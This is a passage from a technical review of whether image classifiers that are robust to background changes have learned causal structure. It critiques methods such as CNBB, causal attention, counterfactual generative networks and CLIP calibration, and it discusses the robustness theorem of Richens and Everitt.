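The weights are non-negative and sum to one. The second term keeps them from concentrating on a few images, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of that term. The network then trains on the weighted batch, with an extra penalty that pushes each feature towards being clearly on or off.

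This step uses neither class labels nor context labels, so it weakens every correlation between features, including harmless ones. For example, it would give more weight to pictures that show only a cow's horns or only its muzzle, although the two belong together. Weighting also cannot supply missing combinations, so if a batch contains no cow on sand, no choice of weights will make grass and cows independent. If a single feature responds to brown shapes on green, balancing it against other features does not separate the cow from the grass.

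In the hardest NICO setting, where each class is tested only in contexts it lacked in training, CNBB beat the plain network by 1.9 points when the training contexts were balanced (a dominant ratio of 1:1). As the ratio rose to 5:1, the gain was 1.7, 1.3, 1.2 and then 1.3 points. If CNBB worked by undoing the imbalance, the gain should have grown with the imbalance.

He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CNBB helps more as training and test data diverge. They compare average gains across experiments, from 0.3 points on a random split to 1.5 in the hardest setting. But those experiments also differ in other ways, such as whether they use animals or vehicles. Better evidence comes from the experiment in which they kept the training ratio at 5:1 and varied the test. There the gain was 1.9 points when the test reversed the imbalance and 0.9 points when it nearly matched the training data.

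These gains are small given the number of test pictures. In the hardest setting, every accuracy of the plain network is a whole multiple of 1/750, which suggests a test set of 750 pictures. CNBB's lead would then be 9 to 14 pictures. By McNemar's test, a lead of 14 would be significant only if there were at most 51 pictures that one network classified correctly and the other did not. Two networks with accuracies below 40% probably differ on more pictures than that. Still, CNBB beat the plain network in all 16 published comparisons, though these are not independent.

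Tuning could also account for much of the lead. He and colleagues tried nine values of $\alpha$ in every experiment. They describe no separate validation set, and their published curve for $\alpha$ plots test accuracy. If all nine settings were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best would score about 1.5 points above the average, which is as large as the average gain in the hardest setting.

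The same curve is some evidence that the balancing itself helps. A very large $\alpha$ makes the weights nearly equal, and He and colleagues found that the gain then disappeared, even though the extra penalty on the features remained. A stronger check would be to shuffle the learned weights among the pictures in each batch, which would keep the weights just as uneven but destroy the balance.

### Causal attention

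In *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) wanted to find misleading contexts without having labels for those contexts. Attention in an image classifier is a set of numbers that strengthen some of a picture's features and weaken others. They argue that ordinary attention makes the problem worse when contexts change, because it strengthens whatever predicts the label in training, including the ground under a bird.

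One remedy is to group the training pictures by context and look for features that predict the class equally well in every group. But some combinations, such as a fish in the sky, hardly exist, so researchers have to merge contexts into larger groups. Wang, Zhou and colleagues warn that if all the birds in one merged group are flying, spread wings seem to be part of the context, and training may suppress this useful feature along with the sky.

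Their method, CaaM (causal attention module), forms its own groups. It computes an attention value between 0 and 1 for each feature and position and splits the features into two complementary parts. With a value of 0.9, for example, nine tenths of the feature's strength goes to the part meant for the object and one tenth to the part meant for the context. Training then alternates between two steps:

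1. The network learns to classify pictures from the object part, with a penalty if the best way to use that part differs between groups. A second classifier learns to predict the same labels from the context part.
2. The method reassigns pictures to groups so that the relation between the context part and the label differs as much as possible from one group to another.

If the context part represents scenery, the second step might put birds on the ground and bears in water into one group, and birds in water and bears on the ground into another. Scenery then predicts opposite labels in the two groups, so the penalty discourages the object part from using it. At test time, the classifier uses only the object part.

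For the NICO test, Wang, Zhou and colleagues used seven contexts for each of the ten animals in training and reserved three others for testing. They made the training contexts very uneven, keeping all the pictures from the most common context but only 2% from the rarest.

| Method, on a ResNet-18 | Accuracy on the NICO test |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.61% |
| Ordinary training with a standard attention module | 42.46% |
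| Mixup (blends pairs of pictures and their labels) | 41.46% |
| Invariant risk minimization, with context labels | 41.46% |
| ReBias (discourages features that a network limited to small patches can also learn) | 45.23% |
| CaaM, with groups based on context labels | 45.77% |
| CaaM, with its own groups | 46.62% |

Invariant risk minimization, introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues, is also designed to find features that work equally well in every group, but here it did worse than ordinary training. A method derived from causal reasoning therefore does not always improve results.

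CaaM's lead of four percentage points over ordinary training is probably not due to chance. Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe a test with 50 pictures for each familiar context and 100 for each reserved one, but NICO has only 50 pictures of rats in each of the three contexts reserved for rats. Most of the published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 1,300 pictures. In a set of that size, CaaM leads ordinary training by 52 pictures and ReBias by 18. The lead over ReBias would be statistically significant only if there were at most 84 pictures that one method got right and the other got wrong, which is doubtful.

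The most useful ablation (a test that removes one part of a method) replaces the learned groups with random ones. Accuracy fell from 46.62% to 43.38%, less than a percentage point above ordinary training, so the choice of groups matters and the new attention design alone does not explain the gain. Groups based on context labels gave most of the same gain, and letting the method form its own groups added less than a percentage point.

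But these groups need not correspond to contexts, because the second step looks for any feature whose relation to the label can be made to vary. In NICO, that could be a bear's colour as easily as the snow behind it. CaaM's mathematical argument depends on the object's features keeping the same relation to the label in every group, so it cannot prove that the object part contains only the object. In a direct check on pictures with bounding boxes, 78.4% of CaaM's attention fell inside the box, compared with 69.7% for standard attention.

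The pattern of gains also suggests that part of CaaM's improvement is general and does not come from discouraging the use of context. Accuracy was 13.37% higher than with standard attention in rare contexts and 9.64% higher in frequent ones. These must be relative gains, since the overall gain was about four percentage points. A network that merely stopped using context should gain little accuracy in frequent contexts, or even lose some, because context is a good clue there.

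Wang, Zhou and colleagues also report results on "ImageNet-9", but their collection is different from the one Xiao and colleagues built. It has 54,600 training pictures and 2,100 test pictures in nine classes, all with their original backgrounds, so the results cannot be compared with a BG-gap. To reduce the influence of common contexts, Wang, Zhou and colleagues sorted the test pictures into clusters by texture and averaged the accuracy over the clusters. CaaM raised this average from 94.40% to 95.83% and ordinary accuracy from 95.00% to 96.19%.

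On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard ImageNet classifiers get wrong, CaaM raised accuracy from 33.67% to 38.55%. Mixup, which uses no causal graph, achieved more than four fifths of that gain, reaching 37.71%. But Mixup did not help on NICO, so it cannot explain CaaM's result there.

### Counterfactual generative networks

Sauer and Geiger start from the idea that separate processes produce an object's shape, its texture and its background, so that each can change while the others stay the same. Their counterfactual generative network, or CGN, has one component for each. The shape component draws a mask $m$, which is close to 1 where the object is and close to 0 elsewhere. The texture component draws a surface $f$, and the background component draws a scene $b$ without the object. A fixed formula combines them at every pixel:

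$$x=m\,f+(1-m)\,b.$$

All three components start as copies of BigGAN, a program that generates pictures of ImageNet classes. Together they learn to reproduce BigGAN's pictures, while extra penalties keep their tasks separate. For example, one penalty makes the mask cover between 10% and 90% of the picture, and another makes the object disappear from the background.

After training, Sauer and Geiger give each component a different class. One picture combines the shape of a wine glass with the texture of carbonara and the background of a baseball field. With 1,000 classes for each component, a billion combinations are possible. They train a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of real and generated pictures, with three output layers that predict the class of the shape, the texture and the background. For real pictures, the network averages the three outputs.

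| ResNet-50 trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| ImageNet and CGN pictures | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |
| Mixed-Rand only | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |

Training on CGN pictures cut the BG-gap by four points, but 2.8 of these came from lower accuracy on Mixed-Same and only 1.2 from higher accuracy on Mixed-Rand. The network does seem to rely less on backgrounds, because the difference in probits also fell, from 0.29 to 0.13. The benefit is small if only accuracy matters. On a mixture of Original and Mixed-Rand pictures, the CGN network would be more accurate only if more than 54% came from Mixed-Rand.

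The last row is an unequal comparison between CGN and the plain baseline, which does much worse. The Mixed-Rand network trained on about 45,000 edited pictures, whereas the CGN network started from ImageNet weights and continued to train on real photographs. Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that the smaller training set may explain the baseline's low accuracy. A fair baseline would start from the same weights and train on equal numbers of real photographs and pasted objects on random backgrounds. If it matched CGN, cutting and pasting would be enough, and CGN's three components would be useful mainly where nobody has outlined the objects.

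Sauer and Geiger ran a control of this kind on handwritten digits. In their version of Colored MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own colour in training, but colours are random in the test. Training on real digits alone gave 35.9% test accuracy. Adding pictures from an ordinary generator, which reproduced the link between digit and colour, gave 40.7%, and adding CGN pictures instead gave 95.1%. In a harder version with textured digits and backgrounds, the three results were 10.1%, 10.4% and 85.7%. Extra pictures therefore did little unless they broke the correlation. On ImageNet, the published ablations measure the quality of the generated pictures and do not show which part of CGN reduces the BG-gap.

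The classifier learns by ordinary training on these decorrelated pictures, much like the Mixed-Rand network. Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that they assume the causal structure is known. They chose the three components and how to combine them, and decided that shape should determine the digit's class. In an appendix they drop the last assumption. They trained separate classifiers for a digit's shape, its colour and the background colour, and tested each on data where the colours agreed with the label 90%, 95% or 100% of the time. The shape classifier's accuracy stayed at about 85%, while the background classifier's rose from 82% to 90%. They could identify shape by its stable accuracy, but they still had to supply the three candidates and data in which the correlations varied.

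Later papers criticize this dependence on a fixed design. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) objects that the design does not carry over to problems where nobody knows how many factors produce a picture, and that training a separate generator for each factor is infeasible. A survey, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), also describes CGN as computationally demanding. The objection about computation is weaker than it sounds, since Sauer and Geiger trained their ImageNet version in 12 hours on one consumer graphics card, though only because they could start from BigGAN. The objection about unknown factors is harder to answer, since Sauer and Geiger themselves say that the approach breaks down for scenes with several objects and for medical images with no clear foreground.

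### Correcting CLIP without retraining

In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) reduce CLIP's reliance on backgrounds without retraining it. They edit the list of numbers that CLIP computes for a picture.

They first estimate how much each patch of the picture contributes to that list and how well each patch matches any of the class names. Patches that match a class well count mostly as object, and the others count mostly as background. This gives one list of numbers for the object and one for the background. The correction then subtracts part of what the background alone would score for each class $c$:

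$$\text{corrected score}(c)=\text{score of picture}(c)-\lambda\times\text{score of background}(c).$$

Suppose a photograph of a cow on a beach scores 0.25 for "cow" and 0.27 for "seal", and the beach alone scores 0.15 for "cow" and 0.22 for "seal". With $\lambda$ at 0.5, subtracting half of the beach's scores leaves 0.175 for "cow" and 0.16 for "seal", so the answer changes from "seal" to "cow". Peng and colleagues also blend the object's numbers with those of many other scenes and average the results. The scenes can come from an outside collection of photographs, other pictures in the same batch or written descriptions.

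This blending is presented as a simulated intervention, but CLIP is never run on a picture of the cow in a new scene, and it might respond differently to a real one. A tester could check this directly with ImageNet-9 by comparing the blended numbers with those CLIP computes for the same object pasted onto a new background. The method also relies on CLIP to tell object from background. If CLIP associates water strongly with "albatross", some of the water will count as part of the bird.

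On NICO, Peng and colleagues compare accuracy in the worst context for each of the 19 classes and report consistent gains for all three sources of scenes. But NICO's worst contexts may be colours or actions, so not all of these gains concern backgrounds. UrbanCars better isolates the effect of the background because it varies the scene and a second object separately.

| CLIP ViT-B/16 on UrbanCars | Usual scene and object | Unusual scene | Unusual second object |
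|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82.0% | 37.2% | 70.0% |
| Corrected, scenes from an outside collection | 86.4% | 45.6% | 73.6% |
| Corrected, scenes from the same batch | 88.0% | 45.6% | 71.2% |
| Corrected, scenes described in words | 89.6% | 48.0% | 78.0% |

The best version gained 10.8 points on unusual scenes and 7.6 points on ordinary ones. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of scene shrank only from 44.8 to 41.6 points, and in probits it grew slightly, from 1.24 to 1.31. The correction therefore made CLIP more accurate without clearly making it less dependent on the scene. UrbanCars has two types of car, so even the corrected accuracy of 48.0% on unusual scenes is no better than guessing.

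The evidence from Waterbirds is stronger. For the same CLIP model, accuracy on the worst group rose from 50.9% to between 67.1% and 82.7%, depending on the source of the scenes. When Peng and colleagues replaced the scenes with random numbers, average accuracy fell to 59.9%, well below the unchanged model's 77.2%, so the content of the scenes matters. A simpler control would subtract the same amount from a class's score for every picture, which would correct a general preference for some class names without estimating backgrounds.

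### Making the comparison fair

The methods above differ from ordinary training by a few points of accuracy, and pretraining can have a far larger effect. Ordinary training of a ResNet-18 gave 42.6% in the NICO test of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, while a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored between 71% and 82% in held-out contexts of NICO++. The two tests use different pictures and classes, but the contrast shows why a new method and its baseline must start from the same weights. They should also use the same network, number of training steps and extra pictures. If the new method uses object outlines or context labels, the baseline should be allowed to use them too, for example to paste objects onto random backgrounds or to give rare contexts more weight.

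The baseline also needs as much tuning as the new method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared specialized methods with ordinary training on seven data sets under the same conditions. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the best of the specialized methods. Many earlier gains may therefore have come from weak baselines.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Applied to NICO++, the three rules they compare would work as follows:

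- The developer chooses the settings that do best on unused pictures from the training contexts. This is fair, but it may favour a model that uses the shortcut, because the shortcut still works on those pictures.
- The developer leaves out one training context at a time, for example training on grass, rock and autumn and checking on water. This comes closer to the real task but requires more training runs.
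- The developer chooses the settings that do best in the test contexts. This shows what a method could achieve with perfect choices, but the result says little about contexts that nobody has seen.

A comparison can follow the third rule without the paper reporting it. For example, in the CaaM experiments, ordinary training scored 43.8% on the validation pictures and 42.6% on the test pictures. Scores this close suggest that the validation set also contained the reserved contexts. If so, choosing settings on it would help CaaM more than ordinary training, because CaaM has more settings, including the number of groups, the strength of the penalty and the number of rounds.

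Zhang and colleagues call this problem a leak of oracle knowledge and present NICO++ as a way to reduce the unfairness it causes. A larger test set reduces the advantage of picking a setting that scores well by chance, but it cannot remove the advantage of picking one that suits the particular test contexts. The tester therefore still has to choose the setting without using those contexts.

A fair comparison should also cover more than one kind of shift, since a method designed for backgrounds may fail when the style of the pictures also changes. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon et al., 2025) compared 26 methods on shifts that occurred alone or together. Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with others. Simple changes to the training pictures, such as altering their colours or cropping them, did best overall, so they should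 be included as baselines along with random backgrounds.

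## Whether robustness to context shows learned causal structure

A classifier trained in the ordinary way on images with random backgrounds learns to largely ignore the background, so this result doesn't require a causal training method. Some researchers still argue that a model that stays accurate as contexts change must have learned causes, however it was trained, because only causes predict reliably in every context. A theorem supports a version of this argument, but background tests meet few of the theorem's conditions.

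### Why causes predict reliably

Suppose rain determines a region's harvest, and the harvest determines the price of grain. If the government fixes the price, you can no longer use it to predict the harvest, but you can still use rainfall, because a fixed price doesn't change how rain makes crops grow. *Model-Augmented Estimation of Conditional Mutual Information for Feature Selection* (2019) states the general rule that a predictor using only the direct causes of its target still works when the distribution of those causes changes, provided the mechanism that produces the target stays the same. If the predictor also uses effects of the target, it may fail.

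Invariance methods reverse this reasoning by treating stability across environments as a sign of causation. According to *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026), Peters and colleagues (2016) compare several environments to look for a set of variables whose relation to the target is the same in all of them. Invariant risk minimization instead aims to learn features on which a single classifier is best in every training environment.

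But even if causes are always stable, non-causal features may be stable too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that non-causal predictors can also pass their method's stability check, so they add a mathematical condition to single out the causal one. Other papers skip this step. *CILF* (2023), which predicts where vehicles will drive, argues that features shared by all domains "naturally possess causality". By that reasoning, grass would count as a causal feature for cows if cows stood on grass in every training context.

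### Which way the arrow points

A classifier that labels a photograph of a cow predicts a cause from its effects, because the cow produces the pixels. Predicting a harvest from rain goes from cause to effect. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, also draw their example of a classification task with an arrow from the label to the features. No set of pixels then contains the direct causes of the class, so the argument about rain and harvests does not apply to images as it stands.

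With the arrow in this direction, what stays stable is how cows look. The probability that an animal with a given look is a cow can still change. Take the earlier example in which an animal's shape points to the right class 80% of the time, and leave out the background. With equal numbers of cows and camels, an animal that looks like a camel has a 20% chance of being a cow. If nine in ten animals are cows, the chance becomes

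$$P(\text{cow}\mid\text{looks like a camel})=\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}\approx 69\%.$$

The best answer has changed from "camel" to "cow", although the appearance of cows and camels has not changed. ImageNet-9 has equal numbers of images in every class, so its scores do not show this effect. The effect also matters less when the object is easy to recognize. If shape identified the animal correctly 99% of the time, the chance would be only about 8%.

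If "label" instead means the word an annotator wrote down, the image causes the label and the argument from direct causes applies. But that argument no longer favours the object, because the background may also be a cause of the annotator's choice. So neither reading justifies treating object pixels as causes and background pixels as mere correlates.

### What Richens and Everitt proved

Richens and Everitt asked whether a system that copes with many distribution shifts must have learned a causal model, whatever its design or training. In their setting, the system observes part of its environment and makes a decision, such as naming an animal. A utility function scores the decision, for example with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Regret is how far the system's average score under a given shift falls below the best achievable average.

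The shifts are local interventions, which set a variable to a fixed value or change it by a rule that does not depend on other variables, and random mixtures of these interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that if a system makes optimal decisions under all such shifts, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility. If its regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the regret, though weak arrows may be missing from it. The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions involve coincidences, such as a variable that changes only the spread of the scores and never their average.

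A small example illustrates the main step of the proof. A program must answer "cow" or "camel" without seeing a picture, and the tester wants to know what share $p$ of the animals would be cows if the climate were dry. The tester tells the program that, with probability $q$, someone will put a cow in front of the camera, and that otherwise someone will make the climate dry and let the farmers choose their animals. The probability of a cow is then

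$$q+(1-q)\,p.$$

If $p$ is below one half, an optimal program answers "camel" when $q$ is small and switches to "cow" when the probability that "cow" is correct reaches one half. If it switches at $q=3/8$, then $p$ must be $1/5$. The tester has learned how a dry climate affects the choice of animal just by watching the program's answers. Repeating the procedure with a wet climate would show whether climate makes a difference, and so whether the graph needs an arrow from climate to animal.

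The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the environment. That suits classification, since naming an animal doesn't change it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to systems whose actions change their surroundings, such as robots.

### Whether changing backgrounds is enough

Drawing a background at random, as in Mixed-Rand, is a mixture of local interventions on one variable, the background. But the theorem requires low regret under interventions on every variable. For the cow pictures, those variables would include the climate, the choice of animal, the light and the object's own pixels.

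Low regret is also different from background invariance. Suppose again that an animal's shape indicates the correct label 80% of the time and the background does so 90% of the time. A tester can leave the backgrounds alone, draw them at random, or exchange grass and sand. A program that knows which of these has happened should follow the background in the first case, scoring 90%, follow the animal's shape in the second, scoring 80%, and answer the opposite of what the background indicates in the third, scoring 90%. A program that always ignores the background scores 80% each time, so it has a regret of ten points in the first and third cases. The theorem is about systems that adjust their use of context to the situation.

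If the object is nearly always recognizable, a program that ignores the background has almost no regret under these shifts. But its answers never change with the background, and the proof derives causal information from the points where answers change.

Image classifiers usually get no information about which shift has occurred. This is not an obstacle in itself because, as Richens and Everitt point out, a system that does well without this information would also do well if it received it and ignored it. Measuring regret is a greater practical problem, because nobody knows the best possible accuracy on Mixed-Rand. In NICO++, networks trained on the held-out context did 12 points better on average than those that were not, which suggests that ordinary classifiers are far from optimal there. A further problem with NICO and NICO++ is that their testers create a shift by selecting photographs,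 and Richens and Everitt list selection bias among the shifts that interventions do not naturally represent.

Richens and Everitt reasonably expect that a system robust to fewer shifts still has some causal knowledge, though less than the full graph. A model that handled every change of background well would behave as if changing the scene did not change the animal, which amounts to one missing arrow in the causal graph, from scene to animal. It would not need any information about what determines the scene or how an animal produces an image.

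Another objection concerns the word "learned". The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* argues that the theorem is about behaviour. An outside algorithm, given a list of variables, can reconstruct a causal graph by querying the system, but the system may not contain or use one. The post compares this to economics, where an observer can infer a utility function from someone's consistent bets even if the person never calculates one. Richens and Everitt say that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which is compatible with the objection. If learned causal structure means a representation inside the model, as it does here, their theorem does not establish it even when all its conditions hold.

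### A theorem that assumes stable features are causes

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, May 2026) makes the broader claim that any learning algorithm with guaranteed accuracy outside its training distribution must implicitly encode causal structure. Its theorem divides features into causal ones and spurious ones, whose relation to the target varies between environments. It states that a predictor built from the causal features has the lowest possible error in every environment, while any predictor that uses spurious features has a higher error in at least one.

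The division already assumes most of the conclusion. In the proof, Fokoué writes that a feature whose relation to the target never changed "would be invariant and hence causal". The proof can show at most that reliable prediction requires stable features, and it has to assume that stable features are causes.

The claim about spurious features is also too strong. Suppose the causes of a label predict it correctly 80% of the time in every environment, while a background clue predicts it correctly 85% of the time in some environments and 95% in others. The clue is spurious by Fokoué's definition because its reliability varies. Yet a rule based on the clue is wrong at most 15% of the time, compared with 20% for a rule based on the causes. The proof shows that the relation between clue and label changes, but the clue can still predict the label better than the causes do.

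The guarantee for causal features depends on an equation that computes the target from those features. In a photograph of a cow, the target causes the features instead. The proof also treats observing a feature as equivalent to setting it by hand, which fails if a hidden factor influences both the feature and the target.

### Shortcuts inside the object

When a tester cuts out an animal and pastes it onto another background, its fur and markings move with it. A classifier that identifies cows by their black and white patches could therefore pass a background-swap test and still mistake a Dalmatian for a cow.

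*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* compares models on both backgrounds and textures. SWAG, a vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, relied less on backgrounds than a similar network trained only on ImageNet, with a BG-gap of 2.9 points against 6.5. But it did no better on Stylized ImageNet, which changes the texture of pictures by giving them the style of other images. SWAG lost 63.5 points there, and the ImageNet network lost 61.4. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, SWAG lost only 12.3 points, against 53.2 for the ImageNet network, but its pretraining pictures may have included many such renditions.

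The UrbanCars dataset allows a more controlled test. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a second object to its right, and a scene behind them. "Urban" cars are types such as sedans and hatchbacks, and "country" cars are types such as trucks and vans. In training, 95% of urban cars appear in urban scenes such as alleys, and 95% appear next to urban objects such as fire hydrants. Country cars appear at the same rates in country scenes, such as forest or field roads, and next to country objects such as cows. The scene and the second object are independent given the type of car, so both match the wrong type in only 0.25% of the training pictures.

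The table compares ResNet-50 results from ordinary training, three versions of group DRO, and the paper's own method, Last Layer Ensemble. Group DRO concentrates on the groups of pictures with the highest error, so it needs labels for the shortcuts that define the groups.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Drop with unusual scene | Drop with unusual second object | Drop with both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
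| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, scene labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, second-object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO with scene labels cut the drop on unusual scenes to about four points but more than doubled the drop on unusual second objects. A tester who changed only the scene would see a large improvement and could easily mistake it for better recognition of cars. Group DRO with labels for the second object reduced the drop on unusual second objects but doubled the drop on unusual scenes.

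Odds help to explain why the two shortcuts lower accuracy so much more together than either does alone. Each favours the usual type of car by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. If only the scene is misleading, the second object cancels it out and the answer depends on the car. If both are misleading, the odds against the right answer are 19 × 19, or 361 to 1, and the network needs stronger evidence than that from the car itself to answer correctly. The ordinary network was right on only 28.4% of such pictures.

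The order in which the network learns the shortcuts adds to the difficulty. After one pass through the training data, its answers agreed with the scene 82.6% of the time and with the second object 60.6% of the time. After another pass, both figures were a little over 70%. Some methods use an early version of the network to decide which shortcut to correct, so their choice depends on when they stop training that version.

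Evidence from ordinary ImageNet pictures is weaker. Many training pictures in the "carton" class carry a Chinese watermark, and ImageNet-W adds a similar watermark to every validation picture. This reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points, so the watermark is clearly a shortcut. The claim that correcting for backgrounds makes this shortcut worse depends on only a few pictures. Training on changed backgrounds narrowed the BG-gap from 5.2 to 4.7 points, while the watermark's effect on cartons grew from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so that six-point increase amounts to three pictures. Across all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy slightly less after this training than before it.

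Last Layer Ensemble reduced all three drops on UrbanCars. It trains a separate final layer on each kind of edited picture, and another layer that estimates which kind of change a new picture contains and weights the answers accordingly. This works because the researchers specified which kinds of shortcut to expect. Robustness to many factors is better evidence for the causal reading than robustness to one, but robustness to a list of known shortcuts does not rule out reliance on others, and here people again supplied the knowledge of what to vary.

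### When stability is uninformative

A feature can be stable in every training context and still contribute nothing to the model's answers. In *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, Cheng and Li (2026) give background patterns and traces of how pictures were taken or processed as examples. They distinguish two kinds of stability. The first is that a feature has the same distribution for each class in every context, which a researcher can check by observation. The second, which is a separate question, is that deliberately changing the feature would have the same effect in every context.

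Cheng and Li's test splits a network's features into segments and edits one segment at a time. To measure necessity, they replace the segment with one taken from other pictures and count how often the network's answer stays right. To measure sufficiency, they keep the segment, replace all the others, and count how often the answer is wrong. They call a segment causally effective if both counts are low.

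This procedure finds what affects the model's answer, which may not be what distinguishes the animals. Suppose a program classifies animals by background alone, and the background indicates the correct animal 90% of the time. The program is right 90% of the time when the test keeps the background segment and replaces everything else, but only half the time when the test replaces the background segment at random. The test would therefore rate the background as highly effective. Comparing contexts would reveal the shortcut only if the background indicated the wrong animal in some of them.

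Cheng and Li also point out that a network's features have no unique set of coordinates. Two features $a$ and $b$ carry the same information as $a+b$ and $a-b$, and a suitably adjusted classifier gives the same answers with either pair. But changing $a$ alone changes both $a+b$ and $a-b$, so "editing one feature" means something different depending on which pair is used. The test works only if each segment represents the same thing in every context, which is hard to verify.

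Training for stability can also select the wrong features. Let $y$ be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let a scene have two clues, greenness and brightness, each equal to $y$ times some strength, plus noise.

| Environment | Strength of greenness | Strength of brightness | Strength of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second training environment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
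| Test environment | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The sum of the two clues is stable across the training environments if the noise stays the same, even though neither clue is stable alone. A method that looks for stable features could therefore keep the sum, which points to the wrong animal in the test. A third training environment might reveal that the sum is unstable, but pictures contain many more background clues than data sets have environments.

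In practice, stability training also often fails to beat ordinary training. On a collection of art, clip art, product pictures and photographs, *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports 58.0% for invariant risk minimization and 60.6% for ordinary training. The same method also scored lower than ordinary training on NICO in the CaaM experiments.

### Context as legitimate evidence

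Both sides of the argument so far tend to treat reliance on context as a fault. A third position is that context is evidence that a good classifier should use. People use it when an object is hard to make out, as in Torralba and Sinha's blurred street scene. On this view, the fault is giving context too much weight when it has become unreliable.

Wang and Lu give some figures on what is lost by ignoring context. Before classifying each picture, they removed the misleading clue, which was the background in Waterbirds and the scene or the second object in UrbanCars. They averaged the results of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

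| | Average accuracy | Accuracy when the clue agrees with the class | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, unchanged | 96.8% | 98.1% | 75.8% |
| Waterbirds, clue removed | 94.1% | 93.0% | 85.7% |
| UrbanCars, unchanged | 94.7% | 98.3% | 47.7% |
| UrbanCars, clue removed | 91.9% | 90.7% | 63.8% |

On Waterbirds, removing the background lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on ordinary pictures and raised it by 9.9 points on the worst group. In a mixture of the two, removal would raise overall accuracy only if more than about a third of the pictures came from the worst group.

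Part of the loss of accuracy probably comes from the removal itself, because the networks had trained on complete pictures. Wang and Lu's correction, which changes features inside the network, removed more of the clue's influence by their measure and lowered accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds pictures by only 0.9 points. The correction also included some extra training on class labels, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, ignoring context may lower accuracy by less than the table's figures when the object is clearly visible, as it usually is in Waterbirds. The loss should be greater when the object is blurred or partly hidden.

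Results on tabular data challenge the idea that causal features generalize better. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) covers 16 prediction tasks that use data about people, in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, Nastl and Hardt compared models trained only on the features that have a causal influence on the target with models trained on all the features. The models trained on all the features were more accurate in every task, both in the original domain and in the new one. Moving to the new domain also reduced the causal models' accuracy at least as much as that of the other models. Special causal training methods did no better than standard models trained on the causal features.

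*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the selected causes did not have a stable relation to the target, and that Nastl and Hardt had not checked for this. Some non-causal features were stable, so models that used them did better. On this account, the study shows that the assumptions behind causal generalization failed in these data, but not what happens when they hold. The reply is fair, but treating a robustness score as evidence of causal learning requires stable features to be causes. If causes can be unstable and non-causes stable in real data, stability is an unreliable sign of causes.

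Stability may still be a weak sign of causal structure. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) tested a method that looks for stable rules, using six data sets and the causal features listed by Nastl and Hardt. The method found more causal features than random selection in four of the six data sets, while its ordinary version did so in two. In *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), a model with causal constraints made more errors than an unconstrained one on familiar data but fewer when the correlations between features changed. This is only one example, compared with 16 tasks, but it is closer to background tests because they also change correlations.

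These tabular results don't settle the question for images. In the tables, the selected features influence the target, while in photographs the animal produces the pixels. A clearly visible cow can also be identified almost perfectly from a photograph, whereas age and education leave much of a person's income unexplained, so additional evidence helps more in predicting income.

### Evidence that would bear on the claim

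Changing several factors together, as in UrbanCars, would rule out more explanations for a model's accuracy than changing the background alone. A tester could vary the scene, texture, light and nearby objects in combinations absent from the training data. High accuracy would show that the model did not depend much on any of the shortcuts tested. It would still be evidence only of invariance, because the correct answer stays the same throughout, and a model can give the same answer without having learned the causal structure that makes it correct.

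More informative tests would therefore include changes that should alter the answer. With a model that accepts text, the tester could say that nine in ten animals in a region are cows, or that someone has chosen the backgrounds at random, and then show a blurred animal. The model should rely more on the frequency of cows in the first case and less on the scenery in the second. This is closer to the setting of Richens and Everitt, in which systems are told which shift has occurred. A model could still answer correctly because its training text described such problems, so the tester would need combinations of changes that are unlikely to appear in text.

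Edits to parts of the object can also include both kinds of change. Painting a cow brown should not change the classifier's answer, but replacing its head and back with a camel's should. A classifier that changes its answer when the cow is painted but keeps it when the head and back are replaced relies on colour, even if it scores well on Mixed-Rand. The pasting checks used for background swaps matter even more here, because a seam across an animal's neck is harder to hide than one around its outline.

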